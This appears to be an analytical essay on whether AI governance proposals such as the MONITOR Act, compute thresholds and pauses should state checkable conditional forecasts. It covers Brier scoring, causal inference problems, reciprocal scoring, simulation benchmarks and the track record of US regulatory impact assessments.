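# Requiring AI Governance Proposals to State Conditional Forecasts of Their Effects

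## What a conditional forecast of a policy's effects contains

A conditional forecast is a probability, or some other number, for an outcome, assuming that a named event takes place. When the event is the adoption of a law, the forecast also needs a baseline, which is the forecast for the case where the law does not pass. Budget offices routinely make such estimates for taxes and subsidies. In the debate over artificial intelligence, supporters and critics of regulation mostly make their claims without numbers. Some people argue that anyone who proposes or opposes a rule for AI should state beforehand what will happen with the rule and without it, in terms that others can later check.

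The rules in question vary a good deal. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, count as a governance proposal anything that seeks to gain the benefits of AI and limit its risks by governing how people develop or deploy it. Most of the argument concerns four kinds:

- A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with such a threshold, above which developers would face rigorous oversight.
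- Licensing means that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new in December 2026, would require approval before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The Ban Superintelligence Act would step in earlier: as Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes it, a new federal department would issue permits to work on "advanced" AI at all.
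- A pause is a halt in the development of the most capable systems. Pacing is the wider term for slowing that development on purpose, whether by a pause, a waiting period or a cap. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.
- Open-weight rules govern models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball treats open-weights release as one mode of distribution among several, alongside hosted access to a model that stays on the provider's machines.

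### From a claim to a pair of forecasts

Take the claim "licensing will make frontier AI safer", where frontier AI means systems at or near the current limit of capability. Nobody could ever show this claim to be wrong, because "safer" comes without a measure, a date or a comparison. A supporter who wanted to make it checkable might write the following, with numbers chosen purely for illustration:

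> If Congress enacts the MONITOR Act by the end of 2027, there is a 6% chance that by the end of 2030 a cyberattack on US critical infrastructure, to which a frontier model contributed substantially, causes at least $500 million in damage. If Congress does not enact it, the chance is 9%.

Narayanan and colleagues record that California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same $500 million figure in its definition of "critical harm". The pair of forecasts commits the supporter to a cut of three percentage points, a third of the baseline risk, so a critic can now say where they disagree. The critic might think that the 9% is too high, that the Act would cut the risk by only half a point, or that a cut of three points doesn't justify the Act. *Design policy to be testable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same case for all legislation. It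 describes a conversation with an adviser on a Northern Irish bill for integrated schooling. Asked how anyone would test whether the bill worked, the adviser paused and could only suggest looking at recruitment to the IRA. The post proposes that every bill include five items: a way to measure its impact, a predicted distribution for that impact, the levels that would count as success and failure, a way to measure how bad things would be without the bill, and a predicted distribution for that too.

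An appendix to the economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) lists five parts that a forecast must specify before anyone can settle it. Abaluck asks for the precision of a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet on events. His worked example concerns a biological disaster, but the licensing claim fits the same template.

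| Part | Abaluck's example | The licensing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for outside developers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Congress enacts the MONITOR Act by 31 December 2027 (baseline: it does not) |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people | A cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage |
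| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | 31 December 2030 |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world | United States |
| Causal role of the model | Without access to GPT-7 the incident would not have happened, or access contributed substantially | A frontier model contributed substantially |

The condition is harder to write for a law than for a product launch. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026: MONITOR, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The condition "Congress does not enact MONITOR" therefore covers both a future with no federal law and one in which the SAFE AI Act puts government evaluators inside the companies. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) describes a licensing arrangement already operating in the United States under a framework that the administration had not published, and Hashim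 and colleagues see MONITOR as in effect a formal version of it. A supporter who compares MONITOR with an industry free of licensing will therefore overstate what it adds.

Forecast deadlines are also hard to set. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a forecast due one year after enactment would test almost nothing. Proposals seldom include the information needed to choose a sensible date. Narayanan and colleagues left the question of when to govern out of their comparison of five proposals because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures.

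A forecast about a rule needs two things beyond the five parts. The first is a judge to decide whether a model "contributed substantially" to an attack and whose data to use in determining whether the damage came to $500 million. Without written resolution criteria on these points, the forecast will end in a dispute. The second is a measure that works the same way with and without the rule. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents to the government, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). If the forecaster used the number of reported incidents as the outcome, the Act would probably raise that number by bringing hidden incidents to light, and a useful law would look harmful.

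Politicians' promises can also be turned into conditional forecasts. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte promises that the FRONTIER Act "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the global leader in AI. To test the promise about leadership, one could forecast how many of the ten best models on a named benchmark will come from American companies at the end of 2029, both with and without the Act. An opponent who thinks the Act would make the country lose its lead can forecast a different number.

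### Four things that people confuse

The 6% and the 9% are conditional forecasts, whereas the policy's effect is the difference between what happens with the licence and what would have happened without it. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives the effect only if the two futures differ only in the law. They may well differ in other ways, since legislatures tend to act when they are already frightened. Abaluck concedes that forecasts of the effect would be more useful for decisions than the conditional forecasts he proposes, but he settles for the latter because an estimate of the effect would depend heavily on the details of the regulation. His forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which one.

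A scenario describes how events might unfold without giving a probability. However detailed it is, no outcome can refute it, because its author never said how likely it was. A scenario can still become a set of forecasts if each step gets its own forecasting question. Dan Spokojny's *Forecasting in Policymaking* (2022) shows this with the plan to arm Ukraine against Russia, in which the weapons must arrive, the troops must learn to use them, enough of them must reach the battlefield, and so on to victory. Licensing also depends on a chain of steps. Four of the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examined depend on government having the technical talent to do its part, and four assume that enough capable outside auditors exist. Both assumptions would make good intermediate questions, and both questions would be answered years before any catastrophe could happen.

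In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025), speaking for the evaluation group METR, describes companies' safety policies as if-then commitments, in which a company sets a red line for some capability and pledges stronger security or safety measures once a model reaches it. A company can break such a commitment, but the commitment can't prove inaccurate as a conditional forecast can, because it doesn't estimate how likely the capability is or how much the safeguard would help. Abaluck would rather have forecasts trigger the response, because a demonstrated capability may be a poor proxy for danger or may appear only after a dangerous change elsewhere in the system.

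### Scoring

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Under this rule a forecaster does best, on average, by giving an honest number. Suppose the true chance is 20%. A forecaster who says 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 40% gives an expected score of 0.20, and so does playing the danger down to zero. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the stated one is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so misstating the chance worsens the expected score by the square of the difference.

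A single score is weak evidence, though, and weakest for the rare disasters that dominate arguments about AI. Suppose one forecaster puts a catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 5%, and it does not happen. They score 0.0001 and 0.0025. If 1% was the right probability each time, it would take about a hundred independent questions like this one for the better forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors. For comparison, Abaluck found a steady gap of about 0.015 between the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill. Because disasters are rare, he proposes applying the same five-part template to frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster, and judging forecasters on those. The resulting scores measure general forecasting skill, but they cannot show whether skill at predicting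 release dates carries over to pandemics.

When the outcome is an amount, the forecaster gives a range. Such ranges are tested by their coverage, which is how often they contain the actual result. About nine in ten of the ranges given with 90% confidence should contain it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) applies this test to AI models that predicted the results of economic studies from the studies' published plans. The models' ranges had roughly the intended coverage.

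### Who would owe the forecast

Legislators are the obvious people to state these forecasts, and the LessWrong post addresses them. It proposes no penalty when a bill falls short of its forecast, but its author expects outside groups to start rating lawmakers on their predictions. The idea is older than the AI debate. In *Understanding the Federal Deficit, Part 1* (1984), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Thomas Humbert wanted every congressional initiative that relied on an economic forecast to include the track record of the agency that made the forecast.

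British agencies already face a similar requirement. According to VoxEU, the department behind a piece of legislation must prepare an impact assessment with lower, central and upper estimates of costs and benefits. Only public opinion can hold campaigners and commentators to such a standard. A writer for Good Authority finds it strange that the public knows more about the accuracy of Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska who excelled in forecasting tournaments, than about that of the columnist Paul Krugman, whom decision-makers read.

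US guidance places a similar duty on listed companies, which must predict whether pending legislation is "reasonably likely" to pass and, if so, disclose how it would affect their finances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Prediction* (2022), the legal scholars Masur and Nash found that such guidance on climate change added nothing to the public stock of predictions. They blame weak enforcement, manipulation by the companies, and the small size of the effects, but still prefer rules that force predictions to the alternatives. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett, 2024) suggests a related duty for AI developers, who would have to state and defend the assumptions behind their safety evaluations.

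Opponents of a rule should also state conditional forecasts, because "this bill will drive developers abroad" and "nothing bad will happen if we wait" are both claims about a policy's effects.

How binding the duty should be is a separate choice. Under a norm, a proposer who offers no forecast loses some credibility with editors, funders or committee members. A legal requirement gives somebody the power to reject or delay a proposal that lacks one. The newsletter Transformer describes a similar range of views on if-then commitments, in which some people want voluntary promises, some want governments to make companies write and keep promises of their own choosing, and others want governments to write the rules. A forecasting duty could likewise prescribe which outcome to forecast or leave that choice to the proposer. The law can cover agencies and companies, but it would be hard to apply to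 a campaigner or a senator giving a speech, so for them a norm is probably the only option.

### The argument for the requirement

The case for such a duty rests on four premises:

1. Others can check a stated forecast.
2. Checking makes forecasters more accurate, or at least more candid.
3. Better forecasts change decisions.
4. The duty costs less than it gains.

Forecasts are easiest to check when somebody later runs a proper study. The economics paper compared its AI forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts clearly beat both a forecast of no effect and one based on the average of other papers. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) has a dataset of 1,260 AI policies on which models must predict whether a policy will pass, whom it will affect, and who will gain or lose. Part of the answer key comes from expert analyses, so models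 are scored partly on whether they agree with analysts. Sceptics think the hardest questions can't be forecast at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, on the risk from human-level AI: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." If they are right, the rest of the argument is much weaker, though two people who each write down a number would still find out what they disagree about, even if nobody ever learns who was right.

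The best argument that a requirement would make policy proposals more candid comes from the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. He told a conference panel that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and that prominent experts have little reason to be more exact because doing so can at best preserve their status and more often lowers it (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Requiring forecasts would rule out such phrases. Readers of the LessWrong post were more pessimistic, arguing that the same incentive gives politicians who fear blame more than they want credit a strong reason to choose targets they cannot miss.

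The premise about decisions has the least support. Spokojny reports that trained forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% in a four-year tournament, but that the policy process essentially ignored the forecasts. He hopes forecasts tied to specific options will be more useful, because they would require officials to name goals that might not be met, but he admits that nobody had rigorously studied whether this works.

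Spokojny expects such forecasts to take money, slow decisions and meet resistance from the officials whose judgement they test. Delay matters more in AI than in most fields, and Hashim and colleagues already call the SAFE AI Act's 18 months a very long wait. The more serious worry is that requiring numbers favours whoever prefers to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and an essay in Lawfare notes that regulators in other fields have long acted on dangers that nobody could quantify exactly. Supporters of the duty can reply that it requires an estimate, not proof, and that "somewhere between zero and five points, probably two" would satisfy it. That reply is sound if the duty is a norm, but the distinction becomes much harder to keep once a court or a hostile committee can send a proposal back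 because its estimate is too uncertain.

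## Whether a forecast can be checked when the alternative never happens

The supporter of licensing forecast a 6% chance of a serious cyberattack with the MONITOR Act and 9% without it. By the end of 2027 Congress will either have enacted it or not, so only one of the two cases will occur. Nobody will be able to check the forecast for the other case against an outcome, or observe the three-point reduction that the supporter predicted. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

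A duty to forecast still has some force, because the supporter must commit before the vote to one forecast with the law and one without it. If the organisers score each forecast only when its condition comes true, honesty remains the best strategy. But the gap between two honest forecasts can misstate the law's effect, and *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it points the wrong way. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because mandates seem most likely where COVID-19 deaths are climbing. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y in the cases where X happens, from P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y when somebody steps in and makes X happen. A legislature needs P(Y | do(X)) to judge what a law would do. Prices on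 conditional prediction markets can misstate a law's effect for the same reason.

Karger and colleagues address this by asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy at once and everything else stayed the same, so forecasters need not imagine the crisis that would have led to the policy. They also warn that a plain forecast of the outcome is a poor baseline, because it already includes some chance of adoption. If Congress has a one-in-three chance of passing the MONITOR Act anyway, the supporter's plain forecast is ⅓ × 6% + ⅔ × 9% = 8%. Subtracting 6% from that gives an effect of two percentage points, although the supporter expects three.

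### Estimating the missing future

Economists seldom observe what would have happened without a rule, so they estimate it from places the rule did not cover. Suppose one state makes chatbot companies fix reported safety flaws quickly. Before the law, companies there take 40 days on average and companies elsewhere take 44. A year later, the averages are 25 and 38. The state's companies improved by 15 days, but the others improved by 6 days without the law, so its estimated effect is a 9-day reduction. Economists have also used this method, called difference-in-differences, to review old environmental rules. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the law, and if the law did not affect companies in other states.

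When several states or countries adopt a rule in different years, the late adopters can serve as a comparison group for the early ones, and an odd event in a single state matters less. The estimate will still be wrong if legislatures act in response to a bad year, because a bad year tends to be followed by a better one regardless of the law. A regulator can remove that problem by choosing at random which companies must comply first, so that any later gap between the groups must come from the rule or from chance. A compute threshold also allows a comparison between models just above it and just below it. That comparison fails if developers shrink their training runs to stay under the threshold, and it covers only models near it, while most of the concern is about models far above the threshold.

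Rules about the use of AI, such as in hiring or schools, can satisfy these conditions well enough, but rules about frontier development satisfy few of them. A small number of companies train the most capable models and sell the same model everywhere, so a Californian rule that makes a model safer makes it safer in Texas too. An economist comparing the two states would find no effect even if the law worked well. Companies also react to each other, so if a licence slows one developer, its rivals may speed up to take its customers.

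Drawing lots would help little with so few companies. Suppose a regulator picks three of six frontier developers to face an audit duty. There are 20 ways to pick three from six, so even if all three audited companies did better than all the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. That only just meets the usual 5% standard of significance, and any weaker result would miss it. A regulator would learn more by drawing lots for something more numerous, such as which model releases get an outside audit or how long each one must wait. That would show what audits and waiting periods achieve for a release, but not how far a licensing system lowers the risk of a catastrophe that could start with any one model and spread everywhere.

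### Two hundred quiet years

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1.5% a year. The chance of *n* years without a disaster is then 0.985ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 198 years. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed data less than a 5% chance, so rejecting this forecast would take about 200 years without a disaster. Five such years are little evidence against it, because the forecaster gave them a 93% chance. The effect of a policy is even harder to detect. If licensing cuts the risk from 1.5% to 1% a year, ten years without a disaster raise the odds in favour of the lower figure by only about 5%.

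Other fields get round this by observing many cases at once. Two hundred independent cities give two hundred city-years of data in one year. There is only one frontier of AI development, so collecting that much data would take two centuries, and the risk will not stay constant for that long.

A run of good luck can also mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. By the same 5% test, nine successful launches rule out only failure rates above about 28% per launch. A single disaster would be much stronger evidence. If one forecaster had put the yearly chance at 1.5% and another at one in a million, a disaster in the first year would shift the odds by a factor of 15,000 in favor of the first forecaster, but that evidence would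 come too late to help anyone choose a policy.

### Outcomes that resolve sooner

The practical answer is to forecast the steps that lead to the harm. Suppose a supporter of licensing predicts 30 serious security incidents a year with the law and 40 without it. If the yearly count varies only by chance, two years of data will usually be enough to tell the forecasts apart, because the expected totals are 60 and 80, and 60 is more than two standard deviations below 80. Within a legislator's term of office, the count can show which forecast was closer to events, though not what would have happened otherwise.

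Abaluck proposes several such measures for frontier AI, including biosecurity failures short of disaster, success at persuading people to take costly actions, and the ability of models to improve other models. He cites an exercise in which Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to speed up the code for training a small neural network. The model sped up training about 52-fold, compared with 4-fold for a skilled human. Forecasters could predict the next model's speed-up and find out within months whether they were right.

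An intermediate outcome is useful only as far as it moves with the harm, and each of the obvious candidates can come apart from it:

| Outcome | When the figure comes in | How it can part from the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models that the rule covers | Within months of the rule taking effect | Developers redesign the riskiest models to fall outside the rule |
| Average time to fix a reported flaw | About a year | Companies fix many small flaws fast and leave the serious ones |
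| Serious incidents reported | One to two years | Better detection raises the count, and concealment lowers it |
| Speed-up that a model achieves in training other models | At each release | The ability grows, but better safeguards keep the danger level |

There is evidence that measures of AI safety drift in this way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a systematic review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly tracked models' general capability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to show a good trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, whereas people fear future ones.

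A forecaster can at least show which part of a claim is guesswork by splitting it in two. Suppose a proposal forecasts that a licence will cut the average time to fix a flaw from 30 days to 10, and that a cut of that size will lower the yearly risk of disaster from 1.5% to 1.2%. People can test the first forecast within a year or so, but nobody can test the second in a lifetime.

### Scoring questions that nobody can settle

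Karger and colleagues devised reciprocal scoring for the part of a forecast that can never be checked against events. The organisers split people with strong forecasting records into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median answer. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by researching the question too.

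Forecasters who are paid for matching one another could all agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three say zero, each collects the prize. The paper shows that this can't last if at least one of them is known always to do the work, the prize is large enough, and all of them expect careful research to lead to the same answer. It also considers a forecaster who is tempted to ignore information because the other side may lack it. Large teams reduce that temptation because they are less likely to miss information. If each member has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, a team of 50 misses it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

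Karger and colleagues then tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for bonuses on Brier scores, another (the reciprocal group) competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and a control group did not compete. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. When they scored the whole range each person gave, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. The result is encouraging, but the superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, and on a question about AI catastrophe no event within the contest would allow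 their accuracy to be scored.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The method and topic are close to what a duty to forecast would require of AI proposals, so it matters how well these forecasts held up. The forecasters expected the most effective bundle, which combined a mask mandate, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order, to save a little over 40,000 lives. Their median baseline was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000, so the error in the baseline was more than twice the largest effect they predicted. Later studies also found that bans on gatherings of more than 50 people did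 little, but found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Independent teams can agree and still be wrong when they read the same models and news. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, typically by about 15%.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) extends the approach to other judgements that no event can settle, including how much a measure would reduce the risk.

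IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wrote in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that researchers had hardly measured whether claims about what would have happened were accurate, even though organisations draw most of their lessons from such claims. Since nobody can rerun history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, which researchers can rerun as often as they like.

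Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. The researchers showed four teams one run of a simulated world, then asked what would have happened if one thing had been different. In a game of Civilization V, the Inca had become the strongest power, and the teams had to judge whether this would still have happened if the river around the Inca capital had been dry from the start. In a simulated pandemic, they had to estimate how much closing schools would slow the spread. The researchers knew the average effect because they had run each world many times with and without the change. Over a year, 30 superforecasters answered 100 such questions. Quartz credits their success to starting with how often each outcome occurs in general before looking at the particular case. One of them, Ezra Karger, counted outcomes across 50 practice games before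 he read the report on the game in question.

Karger has since helped turn the same idea into a test for AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to the June 2026 paper, stopped simulated worlds partway, asked 24 models what would come next, and then replayed each world about a thousand times to find the true probabilities. In an epidemic simulator, the models had to predict infections after a vaccination campaign, and all 23 that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the campaign. They found it harder to judge the size of an effect. In a strategy game, the researchers told the models a true fact about how the game later went. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and their forecasts did not improve on average. If forecasts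 about AI laws follow the same pattern, the direction of a predicted effect will deserve more trust than its size.

### The dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They say a probability can have only three kinds of support: past cases, as with car insurance; a theory, as with asteroids, where physics and thousands of small impacts let scientists estimate the frequency of large ones; or personal judgement. They argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe have only personal judgement to support them, because there are no suitable past cases or theory.

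In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the tournament, argue that a good track record on other questions can't settle who is right, because scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better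 score.

Those numbers depend on the design of the test. If both forecasters answer the same questions, and the true chance is always below 1%, the exaggerator scores about 0.000033 Brier points worse per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.00058, and roughly 800 questions are enough to detect the exaggeration. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test in a city simulator, with 940 questions about events whose true chance averaged 1.5%. The models' 24 average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, all too high. Some of that gap arises because the researchers chose questions about rare events, and any forecaster with imperfect information will look too high on such a set. Still, researchers can detect exaggeration of small risks when the events recur or a simulator can replay them.

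AI catastrophe offers no such repetition, and the available evidence on track records supports Narayanan and Kapoor. After the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters held no distinctive view about extinction.

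The best reply questions what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the uncertainty. They say that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development, and that such policies would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. He accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and people who care more about avoiding disaster than about avoiding needless restriction can reject it without being wrong about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to put a number on their own claim that restrictions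 would increase the risk.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests keeping the numbers but reporting ignorance separately. He gives the example of someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one face in six, which is the degree of belief. Up to four faces in six could have a star, which is the plausibility. Someone who must give a single probability might say one in three, which doesn't show how much they don't know. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence for 25% and against the other 75%, or almost no evidence either way. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. However, a Brier score needs one number, so a forecaster who gives only a belief and a plausibility is harder to hold to account.

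For a policy, disagreement over the baseline may matter less than disagreement over the effect. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold could both expect a licence to remove a third of it. But the absolute reduction in risk still depends on the baseline. A cut of a third would be about 0.13 percentage points on the estimate of the median superforecaster in the tournament, one point on the median AI expert's, and four points for an expert whose estimate is 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of milestones, such as AI's economic effects, if the question measures something that matters. They criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about machines matching human intelligence, which forecasters gave a 96% chance by 2040, because it depends on performance in graduate exams.

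### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, which can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose officials will order a pause whenever the published risk of disaster exceeds 5%, and a pause would cut the risk from 9% to 3%. If a forecaster publishes 9%, officials order the pause and the risk falls to 3%. If the forecaster publishes 3%, there is no pause and the risk stays at 9%. Any single published number would therefore be wrong. A pair of conditional forecasts, 9% without a pause and 3% with one, remains correct whatever the officials decide.

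Writing the baseline is harder than this example implies. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. A useful estimate of asteroid risk leaves out human action, since nobody would stop watching for asteroids on the grounds that people would surely deflect a dangerous one. Leaving out human action is impossible with AI, because the danger comes from human action and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. A forecaster therefore has to say which precautions the baseline includes. "No new federal law, and companies keep their current safety policies" is a different baseline from "no new federal law, and companies respond to each incident as they think best".

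The pair of forecasts also does not protect against reactions to the forecasts. If governments read that rivals will ignore a treaty, they have less reason to sign it, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. Abaluck, whose plan would pause AI development when forecast risk crosses a threshold, expects companies to respond. If they become more careful to stay below the threshold, he says, the plan is working. If they hide information from the forecasting systems, he would punish them with fines, loss of permission to train models, or prosecution.

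Abaluck's plan would also distort the record used to judge the forecasts. A high forecast triggers a pause, which stops the dangerous activity, so events can't show whether the forecast was too high. Low forecasts let development continue, and a disaster would expose any that were badly wrong. An overly pessimistic system could therefore keep a pause going for a long time without being contradicted, since the pause ends only when the forecast risk of resuming falls. Abaluck also wants to test the forecasting systems on more frequent events, but a pause would stop many of those too, including the release of new models.

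## How official impact assessments compared with results

Governments have required forecasts of this kind for more than forty years, mostly for rules on pollution, food and workplace safety. In 1981 the Reagan administration told US federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of every major regulation they proposed, and other governments later copied the idea. Agencies report these estimates in regulatory impact assessments. Many of the rules have been in force long enough for economists to compare the estimates with what happened. Some people want to require similar forecasts for AI proposals, and these comparisons are the closest evidence of how that might work.

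### How officials make an assessment

*Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern 2004) describes the American system, in which an agency must explain the need for a rule, discuss alternatives, estimate the costs and benefits of each, and say why it prefers the one it proposes. Analysts start with the baseline, then estimate for each option how many firms the rule will affect, how much each will spend, and how much harm the rule will prevent. They convert the harm into money where they can, such as by putting a dollar value on each death avoided, and are supposed to show how much the results would change if their main assumptions were wrong. The agency publishes a draft for comment. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, reviews the draft and can send it back.

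*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) uses a made-up rule to show that a correct forecast of total cost can hide other errors. An industry has 100 plants, each emitting 100 units of pollution a day. The rule will cut that to 25 units, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The agency therefore predicts a total cost of $20 million and a cut of 7,500 units a day, or about $2,667 per unit. Suppose the plants were already emitting only 50 units a day. The industry still spends $20 million, as forecast, but the cut is only 2,500 units and each one costs $8,000. Or suppose there are 200 plants, each emitting 50 units and spending $100,000. The agency has misjudged the number of plants, their emissions and the cost per plant, yet the total is still $20 million. A supporter of AI licensing would likewise need to forecast separately how many models the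 law will cover, what each licence will cost, and how much risk the law will remove.

Impact assessments usually estimate costs better than benefits. OMB's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) put the combined annual costs of 88 major rules at $34.8 billion to $39.4 billion and their combined benefits at $69.6 billion to $276.8 billion. Those totals exclude rules whose costs and benefits could not both be estimated in money. In the latest year covered, 11 major rules had both estimates and 15 did not. Seven of the 15 were homeland security rules, whose benefits OMB called real but difficult to quantify. Rules against AI catastrophes would probably lack such estimates too, because their benefit is also the prevention of a rare event.

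Agencies also leave out analysis that the president's order requires. Harrington and Morgenstern describe a review by the economist Robert Hahn and colleagues of 48 assessments from 1996 to 1999. Ninety per cent of the assessments included a money value for costs, but only half included one for benefits, and 29% included the difference between the two. Two-thirds included a discussion of alternatives to the rule, and a quarter included estimates of what the alternatives would cost and achieve. Harrington and Morgenstern point out that the review gave small and large rules equal weight, although agencies spend more on assessing large ones, so the most important assessments may be better than average.

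The American duty to assess the effects of regulations rests on presidential orders, which presidents can change. The main one is Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced Circular A-4, the government's 2003 manual for analysts, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. In January 2025 the White House ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to bring the 2003 version back. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new manual had applied to proposed rules for less than a year when OMB withdrew it that February. The January order also told agencies to identify ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one, and to give their "best approximation" of the costs or savings of each change (Federal Register, 2025).

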